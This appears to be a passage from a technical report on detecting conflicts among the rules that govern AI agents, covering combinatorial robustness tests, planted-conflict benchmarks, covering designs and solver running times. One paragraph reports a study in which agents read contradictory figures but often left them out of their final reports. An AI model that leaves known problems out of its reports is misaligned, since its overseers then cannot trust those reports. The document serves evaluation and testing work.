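Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured the gaps in smaller test suites directly by running every test in a complete set. They gave four models questions about images and changed both the image and the text. Each had five kinds of change, such as blur or typing errors, at four strengths, so every question had 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combined versions. The table shows how many questions still failed some combination after passing a smaller set of tests:

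| Tests the question had passed | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The original question and all 40 single changes | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| These and the 25 combinations at full strength | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| The original, the single changes and the 100 combinations at equal strength | 8.1% | 7.05% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly under each change alone and under every full-strength combination, but answered wrongly under four milder combinations of blur and confused letters. Such failures resemble conflicts between rules because each condition is harmless alone, but here the fault lies in the model.

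Pairwise covering arrays did worse than testing the strongest changes first. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each of two changes as four factors, for which 25 rows cover every pair of values. In 25 tests, the arrays found on average 53% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 65% and 68% for the strongest-first order. Starting with the combinations that had most often made the other models fail found about 80% for both. The arrays did cover every pair, but the failures depended on particular combinations of all four factors, and guaranteeing coverage of those would take all 400 tests.

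Leaving out kinds of change had a similar effect. Tests that used only three of the five kinds for images and three for text exposed about three fifths of the vulnerable questions on average, even when they covered every combination of the remaining changes.

Averages hid most of this. Qwen2.5-VL failed only about 0.5% of the combined tests, but the failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses tests with one or two changes to predict how well a model handles three or four at once, and its overall estimates are off by less than 7%. Such estimates are useful for comparing average performance, but far too coarse to reveal a combination that fails one time in 200.

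The failures also clustered, with questions that had at least two failures about five times as common as they would be if failures were independent. Running 400 combinations on one question therefore doesn't provide 400 independent scenarios for the 3/n bound, and neither does sending 400 rewordings of one customer's message.

Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, and about 90% failed again. Of the passing tests they reran for comparison, 0.27% failed for one model and 0.64% for the other. If those rates held for every test, rerunning all 400 would produce one to three new failures per question, so a question with no failures could easily have some on a rerun. However, the passing tests they chose may have been unusually likely to fail when rerun.

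### Planting conflicts to measure detection

None of these figures measures what share of the real conflicts a method finds, because nobody knows how many there are. A tester can estimate that share by planting conflicts in a copy of the rules and counting how many the method detects. If it finds 16 of 20 planted conflicts, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%.

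Biyani and Dvijotham used 349 coding tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the description. They compared SpecGuard with the majority verdict of five runs of a language-model judge, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both:

| Result | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Planted conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Planted conflict declared absent | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict on a planted conflict | 34.9% | 0% |
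| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard but reported that all the conflicts it missed were absent. When SpecGuard failed, it usually gave no verdict, which is a sign that the task needs another look. SpecGuard also produced a Lean proof for 51.1% of the tasks. With Claude Fable 5, its detection rate rose to 72.8%.

Planted conflicts may be easier to detect than natural ones. On 22 contradictions that programmers had introduced by accident, SpecGuard found nine (41%), reported one as absent and gave no verdict on 12. With so few cases, the difference from 57% could be due to chance. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which plants contradictions in legal documents, keeps only those that a checking model rates as strong and unambiguous. This makes the answers reliable but removes the borderline cases that a checker has to handle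 in practice.

The opposite mistake is to plant something that is not a conflict. In 51 of Biyani and Dvijotham's 349 tasks, the altered test checked behaviour that the description never specified, so "no verdict" was the right answer. The shop should confirm each planted conflict with a witness and check that no exception elsewhere resolves it.

A detection rate also means little without the share of reports that are false alarms. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a small model trained to recognise contradictory sentences found 81.6% of the contradictions within legal documents, but nearly two thirds of its reports were wrong. A general language model found 76.3%, and about a quarter of its reports were wrong.

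A test with planted conflicts can also show where detection fails. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, changed figures in business documents to create 73 factual contradictions and asked agents to report anything alarming. Agents working alone read both figures in 50.2% of cases but reported only 16.2% of the contradictions. When a lead agent had to delegate the reading to several helpers, the helpers together read both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the final reports mentioned only 13.2% of the contradictions. The helpers had often left one of the two figures out of their summaries. All three models in the study were small, so larger ones may do better.

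The planted rules should be scattered through the full text, because finding a pair can be harder than judging it. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, tested this with 26 labelled conflicts from a real police department's policies. Their better system recognised 88.5% of the conflicts when it received the two passages but 61.5% when it had to find them. For example, a search for similar passages did not connect a rule that forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty with one that requires uniform on extra-duty jobs.

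The shop's best source of realistic planted conflicts is its history of repairs. For example, removing the exception for flagged accounts from R1 restores the original conflict in wording the shop used. The shop should also plant conflicts among three rules and conflicts that depend on timing, and report the detection rate for each type separately. VeriSpec, for example, could score well on conflicts between two rules but would miss every conflict that needs three.

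## How cost grows with the number of rules

VeriSpec can report a conflict only between two rules. Checking larger combinations soon takes much more work, because n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The refund agent's four rules form six pairs and four triples. The 405 rules that Xie and colleagues extracted from the Model Spec form 81,810 pairs and 10,989,810 triples.

### From 81,810 pairs to 32 groups

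VeriSpec's requests to the language model cost about 35 cents each. A request about a single pair would be shorter, but even at a tenth of that price, one request for every pair would cost about $2,900, and one for every triple about $385,000.

Xie and colleagues avoid most of this in two steps. They compare only rules with equal authority, and they sort those rules into groups by topic:

| Authority level | Rules | Pairs | Groups |
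|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 190 | 17,955 | 14 |
| System | 15 | 105 | 1 |
| Developer | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| User | 87 | 3,741 | 8 |
| Guideline | 108 | 5,778 | 8 |
| Total | 405 | 27,589 | 32 |

The first step leaves out pairs with different authority because the higher rule prevails. This is safe for two rules if the levels are right (the researchers had to assign seven by hand), but it can hide a conflict among three. Suppose R4 ranked above R2 and R3. For a flagged account, the agent would have to keep the flag secret and therefore break R2 or R3. Those two have equal authority, so the ranking does not determine which one to break. VeriSpec would miss this conflict because it would never put all three rules in the same group.

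Grouping by topic leaves out more pairs of rules. No pairs are lost at the system and developer levels, where one group holds every rule. At the root level, 14 groups of at most 26 rules contain at most 4,550 pairs, so the model was never given at least 74% of the root-level pairs together. To test the topics, Xie and colleagues hid the document's cross-references while a model assigned rules to topics. Rules linked by a cross-reference shared a topic about seven times as often as random pairs. The topics therefore capture many real connections, but the method could still miss a conflict between rules with no obvious connection. The program put 21 rules that fitted no topic clearly under the closest one.

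Checking the 32 groups five times took 160 requests and cost $55.62, or $11.12 for each of the five confirmed conflicts. Grouping the rules by section of the document cost $63.94 and led to only one confirmed conflict. Dropping the three-part report lowered the total cost to $47.46 but raised the cost per confirmed conflict to $15.82, because there were only three.

These figures leave out the reviewers' time. Two people assessed every candidate, which meant 26 assessments for VeriSpec's 13 candidates and 442 for the 221 candidates from the version without the report. If an assessment takes ten minutes, that is about 4 hours of work for VeriSpec and 74 for the other version. The version without the report, though cheaper to run, would therefore be much more expensive once the reviewers' time is included.

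### Why 12 tests are not enough

A covering array seems to greatly reduce the number of tests needed to cover all 81,810 pairs. By the formula for on-off factors, 12 rows at strength 2 can cover up to 462 rule triggers, so 12 tests would trigger every pair of the 405 rules together at least once.

The difficulty is that each test would contain too many triggers for any believable scenario. Serra and colleagues show that when the minimum number of rows is even, an optimal array can have every column on in exactly half of them. With 405 triggers, a row in such an array has about 202 of them on, which makes 20,301 pairs. In a single conversation, a user might have to ask for a translation, a business plan, medical advice and a fictional monologue, among many other things. Many of the triggers also exclude one another.

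Even if someone could write such a test, its result would be hard to interpret. A failure could come from any of thousands of pairs, and if one rule makes the agent end the conversation, the agent may never act on the others. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) defines an extreme form of this problem, called *masking*, in which every possible test that contains one faulty combination also contains another. In the shop, every test of the conflict between R1 and R2 needs a flagged account, which also causes the conflict among R2, R3 and R4. No extra test can separate the two conflicts, so the shop has to repair one and test again, or use a solver to find which rules clash.

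### Covering designs and the minimum of 8,181 scenarios

*Covering designs* are a better guide when a scenario can trigger only a few rules. A covering design is a collection of groups of k items, chosen from v items, in which every set of t items appears in at least one group. Here the items are rules, each group is the set of rules that one scenario triggers, and t is 2.

For example, if there are seven rules and each scenario triggers three, the following seven scenarios cover all 21 pairs:

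124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267, 137

Each scenario covers three pairs, and no pair appears twice, so fewer than seven scenarios could not be enough. The same argument gives a minimum for any number of rules:

number of scenarios ≥ C(v, 2) / C(k, 2)

With 405 rules and at most five per scenario, each scenario covers at most 10 pairs, so covering all 81,810 pairs takes at least 81,810 / 10 = 8,181 scenarios. Mathematicians have proved that groups of five can cover every pair exactly once whenever the number of items leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 after division by 20. Since 405 leaves a remainder of 5, 8,181 scenarios are enough.

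The minimum falls quickly if scenarios can trigger more rules:

| Rules triggered per scenario | Pairs per scenario | Scenarios needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 81,810 |
| 5 | 10 | 8,181 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,818 |
| 20 | 190 | 431 |
| 202 | 20,301 | 5 |

The covering array therefore needs so few rows only because each row is so crowded. (It needs 12 rather than 5 partly because it must also include every pair with one or both triggers off.)

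Some pairs of rules can never apply together, which lowers the number of scenarios a tester needs. But a design may also group five rules that no single situation can trigger together, and the tester then has to split the group. Triggering a pair once may also miss a conflict that arises only in some situations. Covering every triple of rules, with five rules per scenario, takes at least 1,098,981 scenarios.

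### The price of one run

These numbers matter more the longer each test takes to run and score. At one minute each, 8,181 driving simulations would take one machine nearly six days, or 40 machines about three and a half hours. A program can then score the rules using the positions and speeds the simulator supplies.

Agent runs can cost much more. When Xie and colleagues had a coding agent look for conflicts in the whole Model Spec, five runs cost $27.66, or $5.53 each. At that price, 8,181 runs would cost about $45,000. A refund conversation should be much cheaper than searching a long document, but catching a mistake that the agent makes one time in five takes about 14 runs per scenario, which brings the total to 114,534 runs. A person or another model must then judge each conversation.

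It therefore makes sense to search the rules for conflicts first, with a solver or a language model, and then run the agent only in the conflict situations this search finds.

### Why a solver can take so long

A solver can include every rule in one query, so it does not have to go through pairs or triples. Its running time depends instead on how many facts and actions there are and how they are connected. Even without "for every action", finding values that satisfy a formula of yes-or-no facts is *NP-complete*. A program can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. Solvers usually do much better because each failed attempt lets them exclude many others.

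The requirement that every action break a rule makes the problem harder, because even checking one proposed situation means proving that no action obeys all the rules. With 40 yes-or-no facts and 20 yes-or-no actions, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations of facts and actions, about a billion billion.

*Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (Mohamed, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much "for every" statements slow a solver down. The test used 1,362 formulas that LEGOS-SLEEC had produced from rules, with a limit of 20 seconds for each. Z3 left 922 formulas undecided when it received the statements directly. LEGOS, which also uses Z3 but first replaces the statements with particular cases, decided them all.

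Z3 on its own recognised all 158 formulas that had no solution, but solved only 282 of the 1,204 that had one. A few cases of a "for every" statement may be enough to produce a contradiction, whereas a solution has to satisfy every case. In a search for situational conflicts, a solution is an example of a situation where the rules conflict, so a solver may fail when a conflict exists.

LEGOS starts with a small number of events and builds two simpler formulas, one too permissive and one too strict. If the permissive formula has no solution, neither does the original, and if the strict one has a solution, so does the original. Otherwise, LEGOS uses the differences between the two formulas to decide which events to add, then repeats the check. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a different encoding with another solver, cvc5, which left only 35 formulas undecided and was faster than LEGOS on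 the rest. Comparing the answers exposed errors in LEGOS-SLEEC's translation, so running a second solver can be worth the extra time.

Rules about time also make the formula larger. If it represents time as a series of steps, it needs a copy of every fact for each step. Ten steps with 40 yes-or-no facts need 400 variables, and each further step multiplies the number of conceivable histories by 2⁴⁰. A 30-minute deadline takes 30 steps of one minute or 1,800 steps of one second. N-Check avoids these copies by storing the time of each event as a number, so changing a deadline from 3 minutes to 30 adds no variables.

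### Measured running times

On a laptop, Feng and colleagues' tool took less than 50 seconds for each of its nine sets of 15 to 39 rules, including checks for problems other than conflicts. Sets with more rules did not always take longer. The home-care robot's 39 rules took 30 seconds, the body-sensor network's 29 took 46, and the dressing robot's 31 took 20. The sets are too small and too similar in size to predict the time for 405 rules.

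People needed far longer than the solver. Feng and colleagues estimate that developing, collecting and evaluating the nine sets took about 140 hours, or 36 minutes per rule. At that rate, 405 rules would take 243 hours. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) also describes a trade-off, since the most rigorous ways to analyse rules with deadlines require first writing the rules in a formal language.

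Running time can rise suddenly even for small sets. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, tested rules for a factory in which a carriage and an arm move objects onto a conveyor belt. One of their methods uses a model checker, which considers histories of any length. Two others use Z3 and look only at histories of limited length. On the four sets in which no method found a conflict, they took this many seconds:

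| Rules (with time limits) | Model checker | Faster Z3 method | Slower Z3 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (8) | 24 | 61 | 115 |
| 26 (10) | 359 | 85 | 141 |
| 28 (12) | 1,143 | 133 | 227 |
| 29 (13) | 5,311 | 138 | 232 |

The last set has only one more rule than the one before, but the model checker took 89 minutes, up from 19. Each rule with a time limit adds a clock, and the model checker may have to consider every combination of clock readings. The Z3 methods slowed down much less, but they can miss conflicts. In another set of 18 rules, the faster Z3 method missed a conflict that the other two methods found.

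Larger tests exist for simpler rules. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) checks new network access rules against lists of 20, 200 and 2,000 existing ones. Checking time rose with list length and network size, although separate lists can be checked in parallel. False alarms also became a bigger problem, because long lists contain many overlapping rules and a new rule may appear to contradict one that an earlier rule already overrides. Network access rules only allow or block traffic, so these tests do not show how long a full query would take for hundreds of rules with deadlines, exceptions and many possible actions.

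### Skipping rules that cannot interact

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) gives each rule one or more category tags and has a language model compare only rules that share a tag, so that the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the square of the number of rules.

A method that defines too narrowly what conflicting rules have in common can miss most conflicts. *SHACR* (2026) tests conflict detectors on 203 smart-home rules with 88 known conflicts. Two older methods look only for rules that give opposite commands to the same device, such as turning a lamp on and off. Only 38 of the 88 conflicts (43%) have this form, so these methods cannot find the other 50.

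A solver can safely skip combinations that mix rules from different groups if the groups govern independent actions. Suppose one group of rules concerns only refunds and another concerns only the wording of product descriptions. If, in a given situation, the agent can make a refund decision that obeys the first group and choose wording that obeys the second, and neither choice limits the other, it can obey both groups at once. No minimal conflict can then include rules from both groups, even if the rules have the same trigger.

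This can save a lot of work, because forty yes-or-no actions have about 1.1 trillion combinations, while four independent groups of ten have only 4 × 1,024 = 4,096. A program can find the groups by linking every two rules that mention the same action or whose actions appear in the same environment constraint. For example, the constraint about telling and revealing links R3 to R4. Limited resources also create links, since two unrelated duties can conflict if the agent has time for only one.

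### Checking only what a new rule changes

Rules usually change a few at a time, so a team that has already checked 404 rules need not start over when it adds another. The 405th rule forms 404 new pairs, half a percent of the total. With VeriSpec, the team could rerun only the groups the new rule joins. Checking two groups five times each would take ten requests and cost about $3.50. Xie and colleagues leave this kind of checking for future work. It would need some care, because a new rule can change how the program merges groups. A new exception or worked example can also change the meaning of old rules, so the groups containing those rules need another check.

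The shop can also reuse the solver's earlier results by storing, for each old rule, an example that triggers the rule and in which the agent obeys the whole set. When the shop adds a rule, it first tests the stored examples against the new rule, which takes almost no time. To check for vacuous conflicts, it then reruns the solver only for old rules whose examples now fail. An example that still works shows that its rule has no vacuous conflict, but the shop must still run the solver to look for situational ones.

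Old test cases are worth rerunning as well, since one of them exposed the conflict that both models overlooked in Mitsui's study.

A new rule can also remove a conflict. In an example from Jéron and colleagues, a machine must respond to each request after 3 to 4 time units, but it is off and cannot respond between 5 and 8 units after a repair signal. If a request arrives 3 units after the signal, the response is due at 6 or 7, when the machine is off. Under a third rule, which this report calls an environment constraint, no request can arrive in the first 5 units after the signal, so this conflict cannot occur.

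Jéron and colleagues use this to avoid analysing the whole set at once. Their program starts with two rules, and if it finds a history that leads to a conflict, it checks it against all the other rules. If the history breaks none of them, the conflict is real. If it breaks one, the program adds that rule to the pair and searches again. Because it starts from pairs, the program can still miss some conflicts.

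Checking only the new pairs can miss a serious conflict in the refund agent's rules. Suppose the shop already has R2 and R3 and now adds R4. The agent can obey R2 and R4 together, and R3 and R4 together, so both checks pass, even though it can no longer obey all three rules for any flagged account. Checking every new triple would find the conflict, but adding one rule to 404 existing rules creates 81,406 new triples.

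A solver can avoid that list by checking the new rule together with all the old ones in a single query, then identifying the rules that cause any conflict. A team that uses a language model instead can look for chains in which obeying one rule triggers another. Following these chains in both directions from each new rule would connect R2, R3 and R4 after examining only a few combinations, but it would miss triples that conflict for other reasons, such as three duties that can't all be done in the same ten minutes.
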